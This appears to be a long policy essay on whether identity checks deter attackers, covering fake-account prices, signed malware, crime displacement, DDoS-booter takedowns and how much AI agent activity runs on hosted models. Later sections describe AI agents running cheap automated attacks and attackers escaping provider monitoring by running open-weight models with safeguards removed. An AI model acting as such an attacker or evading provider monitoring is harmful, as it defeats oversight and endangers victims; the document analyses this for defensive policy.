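Suppose a spammer makes $0.001 per message and sends 500 messages from each account, earning $0.50 per account. If an identity costs $0.30, the spammer keeps $0.20 per account. If it costs $1, the spammer loses $0.50 per account and has to stop or find a cheaper way in. Either price would be negligible to an intruder who expects to make $100,000 from one company's network.

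A site can raise c by asking for more proof, or lower n by closing bad accounts sooner. If it closes the spammer's accounts after 250 messages, each one earns $0.25, and the spammer loses money even on a $0.30 identity. Halving n moves the break-even point as much as doubling c. But closing accounts sooner does little good if identities are free, because the spammer can open another.

### The price of a fake account

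Many spammers buy accounts in bulk from merchants who specialise in making them, so the merchants' prices are a fair guide to c. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was $0.04, and merchants filled 90% of orders within three days. At that price, the spammer in the example would keep $0.46 of every $0.50.

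Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. The difference was less than two cents, because merchants could buy email addresses for about $6 per thousand. When Twitter made merchants solve a CAPTCHA, 92% of their attempts to register failed, but they kept trying and still had thousands of accounts to sell.

Requiring a phone number made much more difference. Twitter didn't require one, but merchants advertised Facebook accounts at $0.10 without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it. Thomas and colleagues say phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times more, apparently comparing the most expensive Facebook accounts with the cheapest Twitter ones. Comparing only Facebook accounts gives a factor of 4.5 to 15. At those prices, a spammer who earns $0.50 per account would still lose money unless they bought from one of the cheapest sellers.

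Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the fake accounts these merchants had registered. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more from ten of the merchants, and 90% arrived already suspended. Prices had barely moved, but with only one account in ten working, a buyer paying $0.04 per account spent $0.40 for each one that worked. Two weeks later 46% of new purchases worked, which lowered that cost to about $0.09. Merchants sometimes replaced dead accounts, so the true costs may be lower, but either way most of the effect had gone by then.

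Google had more lasting success with a different approach. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a 2014 study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, tracked 14 merchants who sold phone-verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand. Partway through the study, prices at the cheaper end fell by 30–40%. Merchants had found a way to get phone numbers for almost nothing. They solved a CAPTCHA to get a number from a free texting service, used it to claim five numbers from Google Voice (Google's internet phone service), and registered five accounts with each of those. One CAPTCHA therefore produced 25 accounts, and professional solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs.

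In January, Google blocked the numbers that merchants were getting this way. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and those of some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. The price of accounts returned to its earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used the carrier that had previously supplied 80%, though merchants had found some internet phone services that were new to the researchers. The effect of Google's action probably lasted longer than that of Twitter's because Google cut off a source of cheap identities, while Twitter mainly removed accounts that merchants had already made.

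### Why a verification costs $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in Britain

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks vendors that sell text-message verifications for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights vendors' prices by the number of verifications they have available, so these are asking prices rather than sale prices.

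The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. This suggests linking phone numbers to real people can make fake accounts more than ten times as expensive. But the evidence is only a comparison between countries and doesn't separate the effect of ID rules from that of expensive SIM cards.

The spammer who earns $0.50 per account couldn't afford a Japanese or Australian number but could easily afford an American one, and on most platforms the spammer can choose which country's number to use. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers will notice where it was registered. The researchers looked at the 30 days before 61 national elections and found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram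 and 15% on WhatsApp, where the phone number shows an account's country, so anyone who wants to look local has to buy a local number.

A website that accepts agent identities from registries in any country would have the same weakness as Facebook. Strict checks in one country wouldn't raise an attacker's costs if the site gave equal weight to an identity from a country with lax checks.

The success rate also affects the price. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If buyers had to pay $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, each successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the first provider and $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, because platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, while a physical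 SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post. That seems right for political manipulation. Researchers have found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying them all would cost $114 at the average price for X of $0.10, and about $5,600 even at the average Japanese price. A government could easily pay either amount. Political manipulation campaigns use methods similar to spam, but they need far fewer accounts and don't have to earn money from each one.

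### When one identity supports many

Prices per verification can also make an attack look more expensive than it is. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identity Amortization* that one phone number can often support several accounts, so the attacker doesn't pay the full price for each.

They worked through an example with prices from the 2014 Google study. An honest user who needs one account can verify it with a $0.14 code. An attacker who wants 60 accounts could buy 60 codes, for a total of $8.74 including email addresses and CAPTCHAs. But the attacker could instead buy 12 SIM cards at $0.42 each and use each for five accounts, which lowers the total to $5.38, or to $2.02 if SIM cards cost only $0.14. A defender who assumed one number per account would therefore overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, or 1.2 to 4.3 with COTSI's newer prices for codes.

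Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better against the attacker with the $0.42 SIM cards than raising the price of a code. If a code's price rises by a cent, the honest user pays the extra cent but this attacker doesn't. If Google allows only three accounts per number, the attacker's bill rises from $5.38 to $8.74 at no extra charge to the honest user, though the limit does inconvenience people with good reasons to keep several accounts on one number.

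Maleki and colleagues also examined Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers. In 2023 Tor raised the number of servers it accepts from one network address from two to eight. In their model, this change made it 8% to 72% cheaper for an attacker to run a quarter of the servers that hold Tor's directory of hidden websites. The saving depended on how much an address costs compared with a server.

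Agent identities could have the same problem. If a registry charged a company $100 to join and let it run 10,000 separately identified agents, each identity would cost a cent. An attacker could discard them one at a time unless websites also held the company responsible for all of them.

### Paying for a good history

Sites can make identities more expensive by trusting only those with a good record. Prices for established social media accounts give some idea of how much more expensive. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 1,590 sales with disclosed prices on one marketplace, totaling $1.16 million, an average of about $730. That average is thousands of times the price of a bare verification, but it overstates what a good record alone would cost because buyers were also paying for an audience.

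Criminals can buy stronger proof of identity too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one shop that sells TikTok accounts labelled as having passed real-name verification and another that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. So even a demanding check excludes only attackers who expect to earn less from each identity than it costs to buy.

### Malware with a valid signature

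Code signing is a good test of whether identity checks deter more skilled attackers. A software developer proves its identity to a company called a certificate authority, pays for a certificate, and signs its programs with the matching private key. Windows then shows the developer's name instead of a warning about an unknown publisher. Malware with a valid signature avoids that warning. *Certified Malware*, by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, points out that signed malware can also escape antivirus programs, which often don't scan signed files.

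Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.33 million malware files with some kind of signature for *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026). About 82% of the signatures didn't match the file or had an unrecognised format, often because attackers had copied them from other software. About 17% used a certificate from a recognised authority. Most of the attackers apparently settled for a free imitation, which suggests that the cost and trouble of getting a real certificate deter some attackers. But many of the copied signatures are old, and attackers signed four times as many files with recognised certificates in 2017–2023 as in the seven years before.

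The retail price is low for anyone planning a serious attack. DigiCert, a large authority, charges $539 for a one-year certificate. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between price and the number of abused certificates, but they compared only ten authorities and could easily have missed one.

Attackers can also avoid the authority's checks by stealing a key. The researchers could tell how attackers had obtained 536 of the certificates that signed malware. In 238 cases they had stolen an honest developer's key, in 184 they had applied under a real person's or company's identity, and in 114 they had applied under an invented identity. Someone who stole an honest agent operator's private key would likewise get a valid identity without registering.

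Criminals who don't want to get a certificate themselves can pay a specialist. In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted a group it calls Fox Tempest, which had been signing other criminals' malware since at least May 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). Customers uploaded a malicious program, such as a fake installer for Microsoft Teams, and got it back with a valid signature. The signatures came from Microsoft's own signing service, which has a detailed identity check. Fox Tempest very likely passed it with stolen American and Canadian identities.

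Fox Tempest charged $5,000, $7,500 or $9,000, roughly 9 to 17 times the price of DigiCert's certificate. The two products aren't quite the same, but the price gap suggests that identity checks make signatures more expensive for criminals. Our spammer would need everything 10,000 accounts earn to pay the lowest fee. The highest fee is 9% of the $100,000 the intruder expects. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, can often expect more. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts their average payout at over $2 million, in which case $9,000 is less than half a percent. Several ransomware groups used Fox Tempest.

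In data that run to 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that Microsoft's signatures appeared on a smaller share of signed malware than of legitimate software, and thought that Microsoft might be especially good at preventing abuse. A few months later, Fox Tempest was selling Microsoft signatures.

### What identity still costs a skilled attacker

Getting past an identity requirement takes effort as well as money. Fox Tempest's customers had to fill in a form and join a queue, where those on more expensive plans got priority. The group's certificates expired after 72 hours, so it needed a steady supply. It created more than a thousand and opened hundreds of accounts with Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft considers it a well-resourced group that managed infrastructure, customers and payments. Few attackers could do all that alone, but those who can hire such a group don't need to.

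An attacker can also lose the identity. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of Fox Tempest's certificates, seized its website and, according to The Hacker News (2026), took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Attackers seem to plan for such losses. Of the certificates attackers obtained under stolen or invented identities, 84% were valid for one year, compared with 29% of those on legitimate software. A three-year certificate costs about the same per year, but the attacker would lose more money if the certificate authority revoked it early.

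The threat of revocation would be stronger if certificate authorities carried it out more often. They had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues found on malware, compared with 24% in a much smaller sample from 2017. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, first detected a malicious file an average of about 51 days after the attacker signed it, and by then the attack may well be over.

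Revoking a certificate doesn't always disable the malware, either. Windows can keep accepting a signature after the certificate expires if a timestamp shows that the developer signed the file while the certificate was valid, so an authority that revokes a certificate has to choose the date from which signatures stop counting. In 24% of the cases Zhao and colleagues could check, the authority chose too late a date, and some malware signatures stayed valid. Some certificates may be impossible to revoke because the authority's own certificate has expired. Zhao and colleagues found that this was true of 39% of the unrevoked abused certificates.

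Agents' signatures are easier to deal with because a website checks them on every request. A site that blocks an operator can refuse its next request without having to disable anything already on people's computers. The operator could still use the same identity at other sites unless those sites hear about the problem.

Identities also link attacks to one another. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that shared a key or had very similar names, such as two spellings of "solutions", one with a lowercase l in place of a capital I. They found that 59% of abused certificates belonged to a holder with more than one, so an investigator who finds one can often find others. Fox Tempest did all its signing through an email address that connected from very few network addresses, and cryptocurrency payments tied it to people who had spread several well-known kinds of ransomware. Its customers were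 therefore at risk from its mistakes as well as their own.

Authorities don't always use these clues. In one case, the authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates after antivirus programs detected malware signed with them. The attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities, and Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those. If agent registries shared evidence about banned operators, an attacker would find it harder to come back. Otherwise, a banned operator might need little more than a new name to return.

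A state-backed group may not need to make a profit, so no realistic price will exclude it. Delay and exposure could still matter to such a group if it wants to stay hidden.

### When skilled attacks become cheap

The contrast between spammers and intruders depends on skill being expensive, which is less true with AI agents. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that GPT-4, now an old model, could exploit recently published software flaws for a few dollars each, and that an attacker could run many attempts at once. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a prototype that carried out an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 in model fees, and for almost nothing with a smaller open-weight model. At those prices, criminals can afford to attack small businesses that weren't worth a skilled person's time.

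A small business might be willing to pay a $5,000 ransom. A human team that spent $2,000 of its time on each attempt and succeeded once in ten would leave that business alone, because each success would cost $20,000. Requiring a $1 identity for each attempt would add only $10 to that cost. If an agent spends $0.70 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand, each success costs $700, and the attack is very profitable. The same identity requirement would more than double the agent's cost per success, to $1,700.

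*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failures don't meaningfully limit attackers who use AI agents, because each attempt is cheap. An identity requirement can change that if attackers lose an identity with every failed attempt. The table shows the cost of one successful attack under that assumption, with a model fee of $0.70 per attempt and some of the prices given earlier.

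| Identity used up in each attempt | Cost per success, if 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds | Cost per success, if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $70 |
| US phone verification, $0.26 | $960 | $96 |
| WhatsApp verification, $1.02 | $1,720 | $172 |
| Japanese phone verification, $4.93 | $5,630 | $563 |
| Established account, about $730 | about $731,000 | about $73,000 |

With a $5,000 ransom, the less successful agent would lose money if it needed a Japanese phone number each time. The more successful one would still make a large profit, and only requiring something like an established account would stop it. So identity requirements may work against a new group of attackers who use sophisticated methods but choose victims as indiscriminately as spammers do. These requirements will work less well as agents improve, because a higher success rate means the attacker uses up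 fewer identities per victim.

The table's figures also depend on the defender noticing every failed attempt and closing the account behind it. If each identity lasts for 100 attempts, a Japanese phone verification adds only about $0.05 to the cost of each attempt, and the less successful agent makes a profit again. The defender therefore has to spot bad behaviour quickly, just as a site has to spot the spammer's messages quickly.

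AI could make identities cheaper too. An agent could plausibly fill in a registry's forms, build a website for an invented company and answer routine questions from the registry's staff. Checks that depend mostly on tedious paperwork would then cost an attacker much less to pass than they do now. The cost should fall less for checks that require something scarce, such as a physical SIM card or several years of honest trading.

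Many intrusions never involve an identity check. An agent that finds an unpatched flaw in a company's server can break in without opening an account there, and if it runs on an open-weight model, it doesn't need an account with a model provider either. In that case, c is zero at every step of the attack, whatever the registries charge.

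## Where excluded attackers go and whether total harm falls

An attacker who can't pass an identity check can look for a target that doesn't have one. Sceptics conclude that a rule only compliant people obey doesn't reduce total harm. They reason that a site requiring identification will keep out bad actors, who won't identify themselves, but that those actors will do the same damage somewhere else, so the rule only burdens the honest people who have to register.

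The argument assumes that every blocked attacker can switch to an equally good target with no extra effort or expense. If some attackers give up, or do less damage to their second-choice target, total harm can fall even though none of them has obeyed the rule.

### How much harm moves

Suppose a measure blocks B attacks. A share d of them reappears elsewhere, and each of those does k times as much harm as the original attack would have done. Measured in original attacks, net harm falls by

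B(1 − dk)

If B is 1,000, d is 0.4 and k is 1.5, then 400 attacks reappear and do as much harm as 600 of the originals, so the measure still reduces harm by the equivalent of 400 original attacks. Total harm stays the same if dk equals 1 and rises if dk is above 1. With d at 0.4, harm would rise only if k were above 2.5.

Commodity abusers have some reason to give up. They probably chose the most profitable target first, so the next one is likely to earn them less, and a spammer who was barely breaking even may find nothing else worth attacking. But harm to victims can rise even when the attacker's earnings fall. A ransomware gang that moves from a bank to a hospital may earn less but put patients in danger, so k can exceed 1.

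Total harm can fall even when k is high. Suppose 90 attackers would each cause $1,000 of damage and another ten would each cause $10,000. A check stops the 90 for good, but the ten move elsewhere and cause the same damage as before. Then d is 0.1 and k is about 5.3, because the average blocked attack would have caused $1,900 of damage. Since dk is about 0.53, total damage falls by about 47%. Even if the most harmful attackers are the most persistent, total harm rises only if some attackers do more damage after moving than they would have done before.

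### What criminologists have found

Displacement is a standard objection to situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and another 27% showed the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell among targets that the measure didn't cover. Diffusion, which makes d negative in the formula, can happen when offenders don't know exactly where the protection stops.

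The 26% is the share of observations in which some crime seemed to move, not the share of crime that moved, so it is not an estimate of d. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the counts only as a general guide because many of the studies had weak designs. Most also didn't provide a way to compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented. Guerette and Bowers could make that comparison for 13 studies. In those studies, where crime had moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction from the measure.

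*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) also found little displacement after police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil. Crime didn't move to neighbouring areas, but it didn't fall there either. Violent incidents appeared to rise by 6.6% in the six hours after a crackdown, but the study found no displacement to later times overall. One possible reason is that officers turned up in different places at different times, so offenders couldn't easily plan around them.

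Online activity can move much more easily. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the closure of a major site for AI-made sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Posts and requests rose on the other platforms studied and stayed higher. On one of them, the rise began before the closure, perhaps because users expected it. The study concludes that the closure mainly moved the activity, and it found no evidence that the other platforms were removing the images.

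### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

Some of the best measurements of online displacement concern booters, which are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need little skill. Many want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Because booters are cheap and easy to replace, police takedowns test whether abuse sold as a commodity returns after its usual suppliers disappear.

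*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks after several police and industry actions with the number expected from earlier trends and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. The first three rows of the table come from the first paper and the last two from the second. The final column spreads each temporary fall over 52 weeks.

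| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Average fall over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | up to about 6 weeks | 2–5% |
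| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | no clear fall | – | – |

In the short run, then, many blocked attacks didn't reappear elsewhere. But attackers eventually found substitutes, so d depends on how long after the takedown we measure it. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers.

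These may be overestimates. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, and Vu and colleagues treat their figure for December 2022 as an upper bound. The measurements also cover some kinds of attack better than others, so a switch to a less well-measured method can look like a fall in crime. Collier and colleagues believe that after the 2018 seizures some attackers switched from bouncing traffic off other people's machines, which the researchers could count well, to sending it directly from hijacked computers.

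### Why the attacks took weeks to return

Most of the delay seems to have come from customers, who were slow to move to the new sites. Of the 48 booters that lost domains in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, often under almost the same name. But the new sites got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. About three quarters of the network addresses that visited a seized site visited only one, so many customers may not have known of an alternative. Those who did look elsewhere sometimes overwhelmed the smaller booters, which then stopped working properly.

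Customers willing to buy an illegal attack won't necessarily take even a small extra step to get it. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study of vDOS, a booter that lost access to PayPal. Only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The others could have gone to a different booter, so we can't take d to be 0.11.

The suppliers became better at recovering. In May 2023, police seized domains from 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. All 11 returned. The typical operator took eight hours to get a newly registered domain working after the December seizures and two hours after those in May. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, but smaller newcomers accounted for most of the recovery.

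NightmareStresser lasted longer than most DDoS platforms. The US government seized one of its domains in 2022 and took the service down again in September 2026, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). In between, customers used it for hundreds of attacks on schools, government agencies and others.

Police have also tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that using them to attack others is illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising, but growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues think the adverts mostly discouraged new users. Someone who decides not to start has no attacks to move elsewhere. Police have since expanded this approach. ThaiCERT's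 *Operation PowerOFF Identifies Over 75,000 DDoS Users, Shuts Down 53 Illegal Domains* (2026) reports that authorities sent warnings to identified users by email and letter.

Enforcement can also provoke attacks. In the four weeks after the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands rose 146%, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police who led the operation.

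### Visible locks and hidden trackers

A burglar who sees a strong lock can try the house next door. The owner is safer, but the neighbour may be in more danger. If burglars can't tell which houses are protected, they have to treat every house as a risk, so the neighbour benefits too.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested this with Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. Police can activate it after a theft and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows it is there, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. In cities where Lojack became available, car theft fell sharply, while other crimes hardly changed. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft a year for every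 three transmitters. The owner of a car with Lojack received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because most of the prevented thefts would have been of other people's cars.

Only about 2% of cars had Lojack, which seems too few to deter a thief who steals one car. The device is a bigger threat to the illegal workshops that take stolen cars apart. If 2% of the cars arriving at a workshop contain a transmitter, a batch of 100 will probably include at least one, and one signal can lead police to the whole operation. Lojack helped break up 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

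In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were likely to have the same device because Ford installed it in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, but 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared as thefts of the same models in states where Ford didn't install the device. This is the most direct estimate of d in any of these studies. If the displaced thefts did the same harm as the originals, then for every 100 thefts prevented, total harm fell by the equivalent of 82 thefts.

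The true figure could be higher, since the 18% doesn't count thieves who switched to other models. In a 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that displacement cancelled out almost all of the gain. The published estimate replaces that one, but the size of the revision shows how hard d is to measure, even with good records of when and where each car was stolen.

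### What attackers can see of an identity check

When a website refuses an unidentified agent, the attacker can usually see the refusal and send the agent to another site. Suppose attackers spread their efforts evenly over 100 similar shops, and 20 of those shops start requiring identification. If all the blocked attacks move to the other 80 shops, each of these receives 25% more attacks and total harm doesn't change, even though the first 20 could truthfully report that the check worked for them.

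Whether excluded attackers move elsewhere depends on whether another site has what they want. Someone with a list of stolen passwords can try them at many shops, but a scalper who wants tickets to one concert may have only one official seller to attack. Checks at a bank, a ticket office or a domain registry should therefore push less abuse to other sites than the same checks at one of a thousand similar shops.

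A site can also hide part of its protection. For example, it could accept a suspicious order and hold the delivery for review instead of refusing the order immediately. The attacker would take longer to learn what had gone wrong and would have less reason to assume that another shop was safe to attack. This secrecy would also hurt honest customers with unidentified agents, who wouldn't know why their orders were late or how to avoid the delay next time.

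British police set up fake booters that warned people who registered that they were breaking the law. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded quickly. But *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post on research by Vu and colleagues, argues that they were mainly useful for damaging trust. Customers who know that the police run some booters can't be sure that any given one is real.

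Monitoring by a company that hosts AI models is more like the hidden tracker. Customers can't see which patterns of use will trigger an investigation. Closing an attacker's account protects every site the attacker's agent might have visited, including sites that don't check agent identity. Just as one tracked car can expose a workshop with 100 stolen cars, one detected attack can expose hundreds of others run through the same account.

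But attackers know which models are hosted and which are open-weight, just as the Mexican thieves knew which Fords to avoid. Monitoring may deter misuse of hosted models in general and still push some attackers towards open-weight models, or towards another provider they expect to be less strict.

### How agents could change d

None of these studies measured displacement by AI agents. A car thief in Mexico who wanted an unprotected Ford had to operate in another state. A booter customer had to find a new website, open an account and pay again. These small obstacles probably explain much of the delay in the DDoS figures. An operator can give an agent a list of 10,000 sites, and it can move to the next within seconds of a refusal. A disruption that delayed teenage gamers for six weeks might delay such an operator for less than an hour.

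Automated attackers don't always adapt quickly, though. Some automated customers of the seized booters kept requesting attacks for months even though nothing was happening. An AI agent should be better than a simple script at recognising failure and looking for an alternative.

Speed could also have little effect on displacement between targets. This displacement happens when attackers have limited time or equipment and turn what they have left on someone else. If each attempt takes almost no resources, an attacker can already be trying every site worth attacking. Blocking the attacker at one shop then frees nothing to use against the next, so d for these moves could be close to zero even though the agent can switch in seconds.

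An attacker could still change methods at the same target. An agent that a shop refuses at its entry point for agents can pose as a person using Chrome, much as phone scammers can send texts instead of calling. When the disguise takes little effort and works well, d may be close to 1 within the same site. To find out whether its identity check reduced harm, a site therefore has to count fraud across all its entry points, not just attacks by visitors it recognises as agents.

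### When the move makes attackers more dangerous

An attacker who leaves a monitored service may be able to do more damage. A hosted model might refuse a dangerous request, and its provider might notice a pattern across many requests and close the account. An attacker who runs a model on a private machine can remove its safeguards, and no provider is watching. An attack that a provider would have stopped on its first day could continue for weeks. Investigators would also have no account records to help identify the attacker.

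Under this formula, the same monitoring could reduce or increase total harm, depending on how capable the unmonitored systems are. If 60% of blocked attackers move to those systems and each does twice as much harm there, dk is 1.2, and blocking 1,000 attacks increases total harm by the equivalent of 200 attacks. If the models there are less capable and the same attackers do only half as much harm, dk is 0.3, and total harm falls by the equivalent of 700 attacks.

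Recent DDoS figures show why counting attacks isn't enough. ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* reports data from the security company Link11 for the first half of 2026. Attacks on European organisations fell by 42%, but the largest was 85% bigger than the largest a year earlier. If the average attack had grown by the same percentage, total attack traffic would have risen by about 7%. The average may not have grown that much, and the data don't show that former booter customers were behind the bigger attacks. But a regulator who looked only at the number of attacks would have reported a large improvement whether or not total traffic had fallen.

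## How much capable agent activity runs on hosted services

Attackers who leave a monitored service are more dangerous only if the models they move to are capable enough. Supporters of identity schemes can therefore argue that opting out puts attackers at a serious disadvantage, because the most capable models are hosted and every customer of a hosted model has an account. The strength of this argument depends on how much of an agent runs on someone else's servers and how quickly downloadable models catch up.

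### The model, the software and the connection

An agent needs a model, software that turns the model's text into actions, and a network connection. The software sends the model a description of the task, carries out the step in the model's reply, such as clicking a button, and sends back the result. Each part can run on a company's servers or on the operator's own machine.

OpenAI hosts every part of ChatGPT agent, so it knows the user's account, and websites can check the agent's signature. If someone instead runs agent software on a home laptop and connects it to a hosted model, the model's provider still knows the account. It also receives the text of the pages the agent reads, because the model needs that text to choose the next step. But the website's operator sees a visit from a home network address, which may look like it came from an ordinary browser. If the agent commits fraud,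 the operator won't know which provider to ask.

Many cloud companies host open-weight models for paying customers, and they have those customers' accounts on file even though the models' developers don't. An operator who wants no account with any model provider has to run an open-weight model themselves, on their own hardware or a rented server. A company that rents out servers has a payment record, but it doesn't normally see what its customers ask their models to do.

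| How the agent runs | Who has an account for the operator | What the website sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the agent provider's servers | The agent provider | The provider's signature, if it signs |
| Software at home, closed model | The model's developer | A home address |
| Software at home, rented open-weight model | The cloud company running the model | A home address |
| Software and open-weight model at home | Only the internet provider | A home address |

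In the last three rows, the website would see more if the operator chose to sign the agent's requests.

### Which models people use

Some of the best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar shift at Vercel's AI Gateway, another routing service, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August.

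All of OpenRouter's tokens passed through a customer's account and ran on some company's servers, so these figures don't show that most agents have left hosted services. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 78 to 131 over the year. Activity moved from a few large developers to many smaller hosts, some of which may watch their customers less closely.

The share also depends on what one counts. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which implies that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open ones. Agents' share of activity varies by measure too. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as agentic or human from seven signals, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly requests follow one another. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending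 and 21% of requests.

Agents use so many tokens because they resend earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. In October the average agentic request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human request. Most of those 86,200 tokens are text the model has already processed, so token counts are a poor measure of how much an agent has done.

Many of the open-weight tokens also go to cheap models instead of the most capable ones. In early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on general benchmarks, had about 5 trillion, half as many as the closed model Claude Opus 5.5. So if "capable" means close to the best available, closed models probably handle much more than 22% of OpenRouter's capable agent activity.

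Figures from routing services also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy access straight from a model's developer, so they probably understate the use of closed models. Developers who use a router can switch models easily and are likely to care more about price than most customers.

Router data also leaves out models that people run on their own hardware, which is a more serious gap for this question. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people most often run small models this way, so total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. Nobody seems to have measured how much agent activity runs on people's own hardware, and the public data can't show whether the hosted share is 80% or 99%.

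There also doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of which models popular agent programs call when people run the software themselves. The nearest evidence is again from OpenRouter. In early 2025, GPT-4o mini and two generations of Claude, all closed models, handled most of the tokens in requests that used tools. Agents seem to have moved to cheaper models since then. In the first full week of January 2026, requests from agentic keys cost $1.00 per million tokens and those from human keys cost $0.82. By the week of 9 November, the prices were $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys. OpenRouter credits agents with much of the growth in open-weight use, which fits these prices. But repeated text costs about an eighth as much as new text, and agents constantly resend the same text, so the lower prices don't show exactly how many agents switched.

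### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. The estimate uses an index that places models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

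Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next strong open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's comparison includes only models that the public could use. Laboratories may have had private models with the same scores earlier, as Raschka notes, so open-weight models could be further behind what the laboratories can do internally.

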